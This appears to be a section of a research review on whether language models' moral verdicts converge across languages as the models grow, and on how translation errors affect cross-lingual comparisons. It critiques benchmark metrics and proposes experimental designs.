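The convergence view predicts that larger models will change their verdicts between languages less often, while the multitude view gives no reason to expect this from size alone. Jin and colleagues' trolley scores barely changed when models grew about tenfold, but those scores measure the spread of a model's average tendencies, not how often individual verdicts change. A direct test would put the same dilemmas to every size of one model family, in every language, and count how often the verdict changes between languages.

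Comparing sizes within one family is the cleaner test, but the models can still differ in other ways. In Alibaba's Qwen-3.5 family, the models with up to 27 billion parameters use all of them for every word, while the three largest use only a fraction at a time. The 35-billion model uses 3 billion, fewer than the 4-billion model. A family name can also cover several releases. Farid and colleagues compared Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, which belong to versions 3.2, 3.1 and 3.3 respectively.

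### Thirteen open models in six languages

In the 2026 revision of *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid and colleagues tested 13 open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They used four sets of questions. MoralExceptQA and ETHICS were originally in English, CMoralEval was originally in Chinese, and UniMoral came from speakers of all six languages. The researchers machine-translated the first three sets into the other languages. ETHICS is a set of more than 130,000 items on commonsense morality, duty, justice, well-being and virtue. They prompted each model in the language under test to think step by step, record its decision as a number, and add a short explanation, all in a fixed machine-readable format.

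On the questions originally in English, the models' English verdicts differed from their Spanish verdicts 18% of the time, from their Russian verdicts 20% and from their Chinese verdicts 21%. On CMoralEval, Chinese and English verdicts differed least, at 18%. These figures pool all 13 models, so they don't show whether the larger models were more consistent across languages. For each model size, Farid and colleagues report only how well the model matched the answer key.

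CMoralEval shows that such scores can reveal little about consistency. Each item pairs a situation with a right or a wrong action, and the model says whether the action is acceptable. The models' average score (a weighted F1, which is close to accuracy) was 0.46 in Chinese and 0.52 in English, about the same as guessing. Random guesses in the two languages would disagree half the time, but the models' verdicts disagreed only 18% of the time, so the models were fairly consistent despite their low scores. They may have approved of most actions in both languages, or held views in both that the Chinese annotators rejected.

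#### Similar reasoning, different verdicts

Farid and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning varies much less across languages than their verdicts do. They had another model, Llama 3.3 70B, label the explanations using 15 stages of reasoning and 10 ethical theories. In all six languages, identifying the problem and applying an ethical framework were among the most common stages, and seeking advice was rare. But 70% of the Spanish explanations stated a clear decision, compared with 47% of the Hindi ones, and the Hindi explanations leaned more towards duty, while those in the other five languages leaned towards consequences.

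The contrast is weaker than it sounds because the disagreement figures pool all 13 models, while the explanations all come from Qwen3.5-27B, the model with the highest average score. Its verdicts may differ less between languages than the pooled figures suggest. For many questions, the prompt also specified which moral framework to use, so it is unsurprising that "applying a framework" was common in every language. The stages are also so general that two explanations can both include identifying the problem and weighing the consequences but differ on which consequence is worse.

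The 2025 version of the paper reached nearly the opposite conclusion about reasoning. It tested seven older models in a different set of languages, including Urdu and German, and reported that reasoning in the South Asian languages emphasised duty early on, while reasoning in the Western ones emphasised outcomes later. Since the models, languages and datasets all changed, the reversal can't be attributed to better models.

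Farid and colleagues also searched the public training text of OLMo-2-32B for the source of its reasoning. Only about 3% of the words in its English replies matched passages in that text. Across languages, the matching passages were mostly in the same language as the reply. They infer that similar reasoning can come from different texts, which would count against the idea that a model learns different values from each language's text. However, they measured the similar reasoning in Qwen and the different texts in OLMo, so the inference needs to be tested on a single model.

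#### Qwen improves and Gemma doesn't

In the two newest families, the gap between English scores and those in Arabic and Hindi shrank with model size in Qwen3.5 but grew in Google's Gemma 4. Arabic and Hindi gained the most in Qwen3.5. Averaged over all the question sets except the one on well-being, the score in Arabic rose from 0.45 at 2 billion parameters to 0.81 at 27 billion, and in Hindi from 0.30 to 0.59, while English rose only from 0.67 to 0.84. In Gemma 4, English rose from 0.79 to 0.83 between the smallest and largest models, while Arabic fell from 0.55 to 0.41 and Hindi from 0.51 to 0.43.

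Taken at face value, Gemma 4 is a counterexample to the convergence view. But the averages hide some very strange jumps:

| Language and question set | Smallest | Second | Third | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 in Hindi, commonsense | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.5 in Hindi, justice | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.5 in Hindi, duty | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 4 in Arabic, justice | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
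| Gemma 4 in Arabic, duty | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 4 in Arabic, virtue | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.26 |

If the two labels are equally common, a model that guesses scores about 0.5, and one that always gives the same answer scores 0.33. A model that scores 0.13 is wrong nearly nine times in ten, which takes some understanding of the question. It is hard to believe that the largest Qwen3.5 model understands justice in Hindi almost perfectly but judges duty almost exactly backwards.

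Unreadable replies are a more likely cause. If a model writes a sound judgment but breaks the required format, the parser finds no decision. The 2025 version scored only replies in the correct format and separately reported how often each model produced one. The 2026 version doesn't state how it scored replies in the wrong format. If it counted them as errors, a score of 0.13 may mostly measure how often the model broke the format. If it left them out, the score may rest on a few unusual replies, or the parser may have swapped the two labels. In any of these cases, Gemma's decline in Arabic is not good evidence that its moral judgment in Arabic got worse.

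#### What higher accuracy implies for agreement

If both languages share one answer key and each question has two options, the accuracy in each language determines the lowest and highest possible rates of agreement between their verdicts. On the questions about duty, Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters scored 0.71 in Arabic and 0.83 in English. Treated as accuracies, those scores mean its verdicts agreed on between 54% and 88% of items. With 27 billion parameters it scored 0.92 and 0.93, so agreement was between 85% and 99%. The ranges overlap only from 85% to 88%, so agreement almost certainly rose.

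This does support the convergence view, but its scope is narrow. Agreement had to rise because the model came to match the same answer key, written in English, in both languages. A key exists only where annotators settled on an answer, and most of these items are short and fairly clear. Dilemmas that divide people have no such answer for the model to match in both languages.

### A wider range of sizes in fourteen languages

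*Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven sizes of Qwen-3.5 on X-Value, a benchmark of 4,750 question-answer pairs on public issues, such as whether Indonesia's economy would surge if companies logged all its indigenous forests. The model judges whether each answer expresses appropriate values. Native speakers supplied the correct labels using a detailed checklist.

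| Parameters (billions) | Average accuracy | Gap between best and worst language | Accuracy on appropriate answers minus accuracy on inappropriate ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.8% | 24.0 points | 69.6 points |
| 4 | 64.4% | 15.4 | 50.6 |
| 9 | 63.3% | 14.3 | 53.5 |
| 27 | 66.9% | 14.9 | 47.1 |
| 35 (3 active) | 64.0% | 17.0 | 52.4 |
| 122 (10 active) | 66.3% | 17.9 | 48.7 |
| 397 (17 active) | 70.3% | 13.1 | 41.3 |

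The gap between a model's best and worst languages shrank by 10.9 points from the smallest model to the largest, and 8.6 of those points came in the step from 2 to 4 billion parameters. Over the next hundredfold increase in parameters, the gap fell, rose and fell again. Some of the gap is due to chance, because each language has only 250 to 350 items. With so few items, a model that was equally good in all 14 languages would show a gap of about 9 points.

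The bigger problem is that no question in X-Value appears in more than one language. Chen and colleagues collected the questions separately in each language, from sites such as Reddit and Zhihu, so the Spanish and Korean scores come from different questions and the limits on agreement don't apply. The instructions were always in English and told the model to act as an expert from a particular country, which is another difference besides language.

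A model that treated every language identically could even produce much of this pattern. All the Qwen models were too lenient. They recognised about 97% of the appropriate answers but missed many of the inappropriate ones. Such a model does better in a language whose answers happen to be mostly appropriate. If s is the share of appropriate answers in a language, then

accuracy = s × A₀ + (1 − s) × A₁

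where A₀ and A₁ are the model's accuracies on appropriate and inappropriate answers. Two languages whose shares differ by 30 points will differ in accuracy by 0.3 × (A₀ − A₁). From the last column of the table, that is 21 points for the smallest model, 15 for the next and 12 for the largest. The observed gaps were 24, 15 and 13.

The share of appropriate answers does seem to vary between languages. The 2-billion-parameter model did best in Spanish and Urdu. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, when it had to apply the annotators' checklist, was strict, rejecting 63% of the appropriate answers, and did worst in Spanish and Urdu. If those two languages had more appropriate answers than the rest, a lenient judge would do best in them and a strict one would do worst. So the sharp drop between 2 and 4 billion parameters may show only that the model became less lenient.

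Among the stronger commercial models, capability doesn't predict the gap well. When GPT-5.2 received only a definition of appropriate values, it scored 83% in Spanish and 57% in Chinese, a gap of 26.4 points. That is wider than the smallest Qwen model's gap, though the Qwen model was far less accurate. Claude Opus 4.6's gap stayed under 12 points. With the checklist, GPT-5.2's gap fell to 15.5 points, so changing its instructions narrowed the gap by as much as making Qwen about 200 times larger did.

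### Agreement on questions of fact

*What if I ask in alia lingua?* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) measures agreement between languages question by question at several model sizes, but on exam questions instead of moral ones. The study tested Gemma 3 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion on the same multiple-choice questions in 20 languages. The questions range from mathematics to philosophy.

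They wanted to know whether larger models agree more than their higher accuracy would force them to. Their measure has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but gets the expected agreement from the accuracies a and b in the two languages:

expected agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) / (C − 1)

where C is the number of options. With four options and 80% accuracy in both languages, the expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 / 3, or about 65%. Only agreement above that counts, which mostly comes from making the same mistakes.

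Corrected agreement rose with model size. This is better evidence for convergence than a shrinking gap in accuracy, because it rules out the possibility that larger models agree more across languages only because they are right more often. Mishra and colleagues suggest that larger models may have trained on more text in rare languages, but say they can't check this without access to the training data.

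Their measure favours confident models because it uses the probability a model gives to each option, not just its final choice. Suppose a model splits its probability 50%, 45% and 5% over three options in both of two languages. The observed agreement is 0.5² + 0.45² + 0.05², or about 0.46, even though the model behaves identically in each. A larger model could therefore score higher just by being more confident. Mishra and colleagues report that their results also hold with measures that use only the final choice, so confidence is unlikely to explain the whole trend.

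Agreement between languages was higher in mathematics and science than in the humanities. The researchers had expected this because they thought culture shapes answers about ethics and society more than answers about algebra. If the pattern carries over to open moral dilemmas, model size may well have a smaller effect on those than on the overall figures.

### Results from the models of 2023 and 2024

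Unlike X-Value, an earlier benchmark uses the same items in every language. For *Moral Reasoning Across Languages*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) translated 2,170 moral scenarios into five languages and had bilingual annotators check the translations. They tested two sizes of Llama 3, both now long out of date. The table gives accuracy on the shortest items, which are single sentences with two possible labels.

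| | English | Chinese | Russian | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 88.3% | 79.7% | 76.2% | 65.2% | 63.0% | 25.3 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.9% | 84.3% | 84.9% | 77.1% | 79.2% | 15.8 |

Indonesian and Vietnamese gained most on these single sentences, as expected if the smaller model understood those languages poorly. The gap between languages also shrank on the longer items, from 15.0 to 8.6 points on paragraphs and from 20.6 to 11.9 on full dilemmas. But on the full dilemmas, Chinese gained most and Indonesian gained only 5 points.

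Zhou and colleagues don't report how often the verdicts themselves matched. On the single sentences, agreement between English and Indonesian must lie between 51% and 75% for the smaller model and between 72% and 86% for the larger, so it very probably rose. On the paragraphs, the possible ranges are 29% to 85% and 43% to 91%, which overlap too much to show whether agreement rose. Zhou and colleagues also removed scenarios with conflicting or ambiguous moral content, where verdicts would be most likely to differ between languages.

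Other work from the period examined model size but not language. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) put thousands of self-driving-car dilemmas to 52 models and measured how far each model's preferences were from those of Moral Machine website users. Among open models, size and distance had a rank correlation of −0.54, so larger models tended to be closer to people. There were large exceptions. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had a distance of 1.6, twice that of Llama 3 8B, which is the same size.

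This correlation is based on how closely each model matches human preferences, so it doesn't directly measure whether a model gives the same answers in different languages. It also may not hold for other kinds of moral question. *Differences in the Moral Foundations* (2025) used a questionnaire on moral values and found that more capable models differed more from a representative human sample.

### Three ways agreement can rise with size

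If a study found that verdicts in different languages agree more as models grow, the cause could be better comprehension, answers that lean more heavily toward one verdict, or stronger instruction tuning. The convergence view is only about the first of these.

One possible explanation is that larger models misread fewer stories. The best evidence for this is that the languages with the lowest scores often gain the most, as Indonesian did for Llama 3 on single sentences and Arabic did for Qwen3.5. But accuracy can also improve because a model learns to follow the required format, which may be harder for small models in Hindi than in English.

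Agreement between languages can rise without any improvement in understanding if a model gives the same verdict on more of the stories. Suppose a small model condemns 60% of stories in both English and Hindi, and its verdicts agree on 76%. Chance would give 52%, so kappa is 0.5. A larger model condemns 85% in both languages, and its verdicts agree on 87%. Chance would now give about 75%, so kappa is 0.49. The flip rate falls from 24% to 13%, but the larger model is no better at responding to the same features of a story in both languages.

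There is evidence that models become more decisive with size, though not always in this way. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* reports a survey from May 2023 in which most models showed no clear preference on ambiguous questions, such as whether to tell a white lie, while a few large commercial models clearly preferred the same answers. bin Ahmad and Takemoto found that GPT-4 almost always spared humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, while people's choices were much less uniform. If GPT-4 follows such rules in every language, changing the language should rarely change its verdict. Grok, by contrast, voted no on nearly everything in Barmettler's Swiss test. GPT-4 has to identify who is in danger before applying its rules, so its agreement across languages would be real consistency, even if the rules are cruder than most people's.

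In X-Value, the larger Qwen models gave less lopsided verdicts. The smallest called about 81% of the answers appropriate and the largest about 63%, when the true share was about 35%. If the items had been parallel across languages, the agreement expected by chance would have dropped from about 69% to 53%. Raw agreement could then have stayed flat, or even fallen, while agreement beyond chance rose. A study that reports only flip rates can therefore overstate or understate how much consistency improves with scale.

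Instruction tuning could also explain the effect that researchers credit to size, if developers tune their larger models more thoroughly. Labat and colleagues found that tuning more than doubled the consistency of a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Zhou and colleagues narrowed the differences between languages without using a larger model. They trained the 8-billion Llama 3 further on correctly labelled moral questions in Indonesian only. Its accuracy on single sentences rose in all five languages, by 16 points in Vietnamese, and the gap between its best and worst language fell from 25.3 to 11.6 points, which is smaller than the 70-billion model's gap without the extra training. Some of the gain probably came from practice with the task, because the training used the same kind of question as the benchmark.

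### An experiment that could separate them

The experiment needs a model family released in at least four sizes, each with and without instruction tuning. Researchers would write dilemmas on many topics, some clear and some closely balanced, and have native speakers check the English, Spanish, Hindi and Swahili versions. For each dilemma, they would ask for a verdict in two opposite wordings, repeat the question several times to measure how much the verdict varies by chance, and then ask factual questions about the story, such as who made a promise. Untuned models often ignore instructions, so researchers would show them a few solved examples and record the probability of each option.

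About 550 dilemmas per language pair would be enough to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in the flip rate from 18% to 12% between two model sizes. Detecting the same fall within a single topic would take about as many dilemmas on that topic.

The three explanations predict different results:

| | Better comprehension | More lopsided answers | Stronger tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where flips become rarer | On stories the smaller model misread, mostly in Hindi and Swahili | In every language, as one verdict takes over | On topics the tuning covered |
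| Kappa as size grows | Rises | Stays flat | Rises on the covered topics |
| Effect of size before tuning | Already present | Present only if the answers are already growing lopsided | Small |

The comparison before tuning is the hardest to interpret, because an untuned model may not give a stable answer even in English. The researchers could avoid this problem by tuning several copies of one untuned model in English, each on a different random half of the topics. The copies would have the same size and original training text, so any extra agreement between languages on the chosen topics would have to come from the tuning.

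Researchers could also use the factual questions to compare model sizes only on stories where models of every size answered correctly in both languages. If kappa still rose with size on those stories before any tuning, none of the three explanations would be enough to account for it. The larger models would then be weighing the same considerations more similarly in each language, which is a stronger form of convergence than better comprehension.

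## How much of the disagreement comes from translation?

A difference between a model's English and Hindi verdicts is informative only if the question means the same thing in both languages. Most researchers write or collect their dilemmas in English and machine-translate them, so a surprising Hindi verdict may be a reasonable answer to a dilemma that the translation changed.

A mistranslation can change a model's verdict even when its values stay the same. A dilemma might read, "Ana promised her brother not to tell their parents about his debts. A week later she told them. Was that wrong?" A model that gives promises a lot of weight will answer yes. If the translation drops the word "not", Ana has promised to tell her parents and kept her word, so the same model will answer no.

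A change in the strength of one word can do the same. Suppose the model rates Ana's act 6 out of 10 for badness, and calls anything above 5 "wrong" and anything above 8 "wicked". If the translator picks a word closer to "wicked", the answer changes from yes to no. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler et al., 2026) gives a real example from the French version of a widely used exam benchmark. "Wrong" was translated as "Faux", which means that a statement is false, so a moral question became a factual one. The model tested in the paper answered the English item correctly but got the French one wrong.

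Translation can also change a story's tone and details, which can affect how badly someone seems to have behaved. *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (Skórski, 2026) describes a Reddit post whose author asks whether they were at fault for "sleeping with her" to break up a couple. The Polish translation used a much coarser verb, which makes the act sound more callous. Polish past-tense verbs also mark the speaker's sex, so the translation made the narrator a man, though the English sentence doesn't specify. Chinese has no general word for "cousin", and a Japanese translator has to decide how politely an employee speaks to a manager.

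Some disagreement between languages would remain even with perfect translation, because translation changes all of a story's wording and models are sensitive to wording.

### Bad translations and model size

Translation errors can create an apparent effect of scale. Suppose researchers translate 100 dilemmas into Swahili, and ten of the translations contain an error that reverses the natural verdict. On the other 90, a small model and a large one each change their verdict nine times. The small model takes the ten faulty texts literally and changes its verdict on all of them, for a total of 19 changes. The large model infers the intended meaning of seven of them from context, so its total is only about 12. The rate of changed verdicts falls from 19% to about 12%, even though the two models are equally consistent on well-written Swahili, which is what Swahili speakers would give them.

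Models can recover from some translation errors. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, examined 250 school mathematics problems that professionals had translated into ten languages. In one, someone walks six times as far on Tuesday as on Monday, but the German version has "Thursday". Most models still gave the intended answer. Other errors are impossible to recover from. In another problem, the original question is how many girls are *not* in the girl scouts, but the German question is how many are. Because the German question makes sense, a model that understands the text better will answer the wrong question more reliably.

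Errors of that second kind lower strong models' scores as much as weak models', so they can hide an effect of size. Peter and colleagues corrected the translations and the rule for extracting a number from each reply, which had mishandled French number formats among other things. These corrections reduced GPT-5's gap between English and French from 17.6 points to 1.2. About 10 points of the improvement in French came from the corrected extraction rule and about 8 from the corrected translations.

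In their results for Gemma 3, the corrections revealed a difference between the two model sizes. Bengali is best left out, because the models often answered in Bengali numerals that the original rule couldn't read. In the other nine languages, both the 12-billion-parameter and the 27-billion-parameter model originally scored an average of about 9.5 points below English. After the corrections, the gap was 6.3 points for the smaller model and 4.7 for the larger.

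However, the corrections favoured strong models. The researchers retranslated a problem whenever most of the strong models failed it, and kept revising until models could solve it. This partly explains why the remaining gaps for the best models are so small. Moral dilemmas need a different check, because they have no correct answer that would expose a faulty translation.

### Translating back into English

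Back-translation is a common check. It readily catches a missing sentence or a garbled passage, but it can miss an error that translating back happens to reverse.

In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) wrote about 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a human right. They translated the scenarios from English into seven languages with Google Translate and asked eleven models how far they endorsed the restrictions. Most models endorsed them more in Chinese and Hindi than in English. The researchers then translated the scenarios back into English and compared them with the originals, using an automatic measure of similarity in meaning and ROUGE-1, which measures how many words two texts share. Both equal 1 for identical texts.

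| | Similarity, average | Similarity, lowest | Shared words, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.955 | 0.876 | 0.825 |
| Chinese | 0.952 | 0.838 | 0.763 |
| Hindi | 0.938 | 0.771 | 0.762 |
| Russian | 0.922 | 0.144 | 0.750 |
| Zulu | 0.812 | 0.540 | 0.578 |

The Zulu translations were clearly the worst, and Samway and colleagues advise extra caution with them. Averages aren't enough to judge translation quality, because the Russian row shows that at least one scenario had almost nothing in common with the original after translation.

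A Chinese scenario that the researchers print as an example contains serious errors, despite the excellent Chinese scores. A hurricane has left much of the country without "power", but the Chinese uses a word that means authority, not electricity. It also translates the "order" of a shelter with a word for a command. A translator would naturally turn these words back into "power" and "order", so the back-translation would match the original and hide both errors. In the Romanian version, a one-word change makes surveillance of the shelter cause criminal activity instead of deterring it, which undermines the government's whole justification.

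Bad translation doesn't explain the overall pattern well. Zulu had the worst translations, but models were only slightly more willing to endorse restrictions in Zulu than in English. Bad translation could still account for some of the difference in Chinese.

A poor translation of a model's reply can also distort the recorded verdict. Samway and colleagues translated the models' replies into English before another model scored them. In most languages, the scores closely matched those given to the original replies, but in Zulu the translated replies seemed more favourable to the restrictions.

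### Comparing sentence embeddings

Researchers can also compare a translation with its source using sentence embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers representing a text's meaning, and a multilingual embedding program should produce similar lists for a sentence and its translation. This comparison catches untranslated text and mismatched items, but it is bad at detecting errors in small words that can change a verdict.

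*Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026) used five embedding models to compare correct and faulty translations between English and Greek. Negation errors lowered the similarity score by only 0.01 to 0.07 on average, depending on the model. Mistaking whom a pronoun refers to lowered it by at most 0.002, although in a moral dilemma that mistake can change who did the wrong thing.

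In Skórski's Polish corpus, the similarity between a post and its translation averaged 0.889, with a standard deviation of 0.063. Dropping a "not" would usually change the score too little to stand out from this variation, so a high average does little to rule out such errors.

This weakens two arguments that translation isn't responsible for differences between languages. Farid and colleagues plotted embeddings for small random samples of their dilemmas and found that the versions of each dilemma clustered together. But a story about a broken promise would cluster with its translation even if the translation had turned it into a kept promise. Li and colleagues point out that, of their two sets of texts, the one with the higher similarity score (0.79 against 0.71) showed the larger effect of language. That is better evidence than a high average score, but the errors that matter most hardly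 affect the score.

Li and colleagues also argue that translation can't explain why the effect varied so much between models, because a translation affects every model equally. The German "Thursday" is a counterexample, because that translation error misled some models but not most.

### Asking native speakers

Bilingual reviewers can catch a wrong kinship term, an insulting tone or an unnatural sentence. Two native Chinese speakers reviewed a random sample of Li and colleagues' translations and confirmed that they preserved the meaning and moral framing. This makes frequent gross errors unlikely, but a sample can't rule out rare ones. If reviewers find no errors in 100 translations, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. Reviewers who have read the English may also miss ambiguity in a translation because they already know the intended meaning.

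Skórski had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate about 50,000 English posts from Reddit and Twitter into Polish, then had Claude Sonnet grade a larger sample of about 2,000 translations. The average grade was 8.9 out of 10, and 94.6% had no detectable problem. Another 3.9% had minor faults, such as a softened tone, and 1.5% had real errors, such as bad grammar or a reversed meaning. Translations of posts about everyday moral conflicts were slightly worse, with errors in 2%.

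These figures give a rough upper limit on how many verdicts a good modern translator could change through its errors. If every post with any detected problem led to a different verdict, translation would add about 5 percentage points to the flip rate. Farid and colleagues found that verdicts in Spanish, Russian and Chinese differed from those in English 18% to 21% of the time on questions translated from English, so errors at Skórski's rate could explain only about a quarter of those differences.

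The comparison overstates the effect of translation in one way, because most minor translation faults wouldn't change a verdict. But it may understate the effect in other ways. Farid and colleagues used SeamlessM4T-v2, a 2023 translation system that is probably less accurate than a 2026 language model. Polish is also probably easier to translate than Hindi or Swahili, because far more Polish text is available online. And Skórski's study used the same family of models to translate and to grade, so the grading may have missed mistakes typical of that family, although he reports that people validated the scores.

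Skórski also trained simple programs to detect which moral values a post expresses. They worked almost as well in Polish as in English, typically scoring 0.01 to 0.02 lower on a standard 0-to-1 measure of accuracy (AUROC). This shows that translation preserves the moral subject of a post. A dilemma needs more than that, since a post about harm is still about harm if the translation drops a "not". The gap was largest for posts about authority. Skórski attributes this to differences in how Polish speakers express authority, but the labels came from readers of the English posts and nobody relabeled the Polish versions, so meaning lost in translation could produce the same gap.

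### Professional translation

Labat and colleagues used professionally prepared survey questionnaires instead of machine translation, and language still affected the models' answers, so machine translation errors can't be the whole explanation. But professional translators also produced the German mathematics problems, so human translation doesn't guarantee that the questions match across languages.

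Human translation can even make models look worse. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, published in November 2026, 25 models answered the same questions in English, in a human translation and in a translation by a language model. The questions came from Belebele, a test of reading comprehension, and XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another.

| Accuracy | English | Human translation | Language model's translation |
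|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | 98.8% | 94.1% | 97.7% |
| XNLI | 91.2% | 81.2% | 87.1% |

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) reports that accuracy was higher on the language model's translation in all 23 combinations of benchmark and language. Changing the translator removed 59% of the gap with English on XNLI and 77% on Belebele.

Neither human translations nor a language model's translations are a neutral baseline. The human translations may contain more errors. Alternatively, the language model's translations may stay closer to the English or use phrasing that other models process easily. If so, they will make other models seem more consistent than those models would be on text that people write.

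### Two translations of the same questionnaire

A more informative check is to translate the same questions twice and see whether the effect of language remains. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, did this with the Political Compass, a 62-statement questionnaire that places respondents on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. They gave it to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large in English, Spanish and French, four times each. They used the official versions first, then new translations from the English by the translation program DeepL. In Spanish, DeepL's wording differed from the official one in 55 of the 62 statements.

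The models answered the official versions and DeepL's translations very similarly. Across all models, the average responses to each statement correlated at 0.946 in Spanish and 0.944 in French. With the official versions, 13 of the shifts between languages were robust, meaning that they didn't depend on a few particular statements. Twelve of these kept their direction and remained robust with DeepL's translations.

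Individual estimates were less stable when DeepL's translations replaced the official wording. Mistral Large's shift to the economic left from English to Spanish shrank from 1.72 to 1.19 units and was no longer robust. Qwen-2.5 went from slightly further left in Spanish than in French to about one unit further right. Six shifts that weren't robust with the official wording became robust.

In the published scores, switching from the official translation to DeepL's moved a model's score by an average of 0.42 units, while switching from English to Spanish or French moved it by 1.37. Without GPT-3.5, which is long out of date and varied most between languages, the figures are 0.38 and 0.98. Changing the language therefore moved scores roughly two to three times as much as changing the translation. Translation probably affects single verdicts more than it affects these scores, because each score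 adds up many statements and errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

This comparison can't detect errors that both versions share. If a political term has no good Spanish equivalent, the official translators and DeepL may have used the same poor substitute. Before looking at any responses, Levy Yeyati and colleagues audited the official Spanish version and flagged ten statements whose meaning had changed. These statements make up 16% of the questionnaire and accounted for only slightly more than their share of the movement between English and Spanish, with 17% on the economic axis and 22% on the social axis. Removing them didn't reverse any robust shift.

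#### The English wording matters too

Levy Yeyati and colleagues also reworded the questionnaire within each language by translating it into German and back. Responses to the original and reworded statements correlated at 0.920 in English, 0.927 in Spanish and 0.944 in French. A new translation therefore changed the answers no more than a rewording in the same language did. This suggests that most of the variation between versions comes from sensitivity to wording rather than from mistranslation.

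Rewording still changed some conclusions. With the official versions, only Mistral Large was robustly further left on economics in Spanish than in English. With the reworded versions, four of the five models were. Much of the change seems to have come from the English rewording, which moved four models' English scores to the right by 0.9 to 2.5 units and so made Spanish look further left by comparison. The English original is only one of many possible wordings, and its wording affects every comparison, but researchers usually treat it as a fixed reference point and question only the translation.

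The Political Compass measures political views, and all three languages are European and have plenty of text online. The result may not hold for moral dilemmas in Hindi or Swahili, where translations are worse.

### Does UniMoral rule translation out?

Writing the dilemmas originally in each language would remove translation errors. But if Hindi speakers and English speakers each write their own, a model is never given the same dilemma in both languages, so its verdicts can't be compared. X-Value, a benchmark that Chen and colleagues collected separately in each language, has this problem.

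Farid and colleagues believe that UniMoral avoids the translation problem. They describe its scenarios and human judgments as native to each language. Since models still gave different verdicts in different languages, the researchers conclude that translation can't be the main cause of the disagreement.

The scenarios in UniMoral are translations, and only the human judgments are native to each language. Kumar and Jurgens (2025), who also co-authored Farid and colleagues' paper, describe how they created UniMoral in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*. They took 16 dilemmas from psychological tests and had a language model write 144 variations on them in English. They added 200 dilemmas that a language model had rephrased from Reddit posts. They then used SeamlessM4T-v2 to translate every scenario and its two possible actions into Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, and checked the results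 by hand. Farid and colleagues used the same translator for their other questions.

Farid and colleagues could count how often a model changed its verdict on UniMoral only because each scenario exists in every language.

Manual checking doesn't seem to have caught every translation error. Kumar and Jurgens give an example in which a police officer must decide whether to arrest his cousin on weak evidence. The Chinese scenario uses a word for a cousin on the father's side with the same surname, but the first option uses a word for a different kind of cousin. The second option in English is to hold off on the arrest and investigate further, at the risk that the real culprit will claim more victims. The Chinese version leaves out the action and lists only the risks, so a model that prefers further investigation in English can't choose it in Chinese.

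UniMoral's results therefore can't rule out translation as the main cause, but they may help show how much it matters. On UniMoral, English, Spanish and Russian verdicts disagreed with one another 9% to 13% of the time. On the questions translated from English without item-by-item checking, English disagreed with Spanish 18% of the time and with Russian 20%. One would expect this gap if checking removed translation errors that caused disagreement. The gap is probably too large to be chance, since the standard error with 194 UniMoral items is about two percentage points.

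UniMoral's items may also be easier to answer consistently. The model chooses between two described actions, so there is no word for "wrong" to mistranslate. A language model wrote or rephrased all the scenarios, which probably makes them clearer than many of the older questions. The low disagreement is less likely to come from models favoring one option overall. Human annotators chose the two actions about equally often, and if the models did too, disagreement of 9% to 13% corresponds to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.74 to 0.82.

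Another comparison in Farid and colleagues' results suggests that translating a question does not change many verdicts. On the questions originally in English, where only the Spanish text is a translation, English and Spanish verdicts disagreed 18% of the time. On CMoralEval, which was originally in Chinese, both texts are translations, and the verdicts disagreed 20% of the time. If each translation changed many verdicts, the disagreement on CMoralEval should have been much higher.

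This suggests that an extra translation adds only a couple of percentage points, and that better translation could explain only a small part of the drop on UniMoral. The evidence is weak, though, because the two sets contain different questions, and SeamlessM4T may have made the same mistakes in English and Spanish, which would produce agreement. Translation probably causes some of the disagreement between well-resourced languages, but not most of it. For languages such as Zulu, the existing checks can't support even that conclusion.

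### Measuring translation's share

To measure directly how much of the disagreement comes from translation, researchers would need several versions of every dilemma in every language. For Hindi, for example, they could commission two professional translations and produce two more with different machine translators, then write four paraphrases of the English. They would test every size of one model family on each version several times. Machine translation would add little to the cost, since Skórski translated about 50,000 posts for roughly $200.

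Three rates of disagreement would then separate the causes. The first is the noise floor, from repeating the identical text. The second is how often it gives different verdicts on two versions in the same language, averaged over English and Hindi. The third is how often an English version and a Hindi version lead to different verdicts. Invented figures for two model sizes show how this would work:

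| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text, asked twice | 4% | 4% |
| Two versions in the same language | 12% | 6% |
| An English and a Hindi version | 20% | 14% |
| Disagreement due to wording and translation | 8 points | 2 points |
| Disagreement due to language | 8 points | 8 points |

The fourth row is the second minus the first, and the last is the third minus the second. In this example, an ordinary study would report that disagreement between languages falls from 20% to 14% as the model grows. But all of that drop comes from the model handling awkward or varied wording better, and the effect of language itself, shown in the last row, hasn't changed. If the last row fell instead, the model's verdicts in different languages would really be converging.

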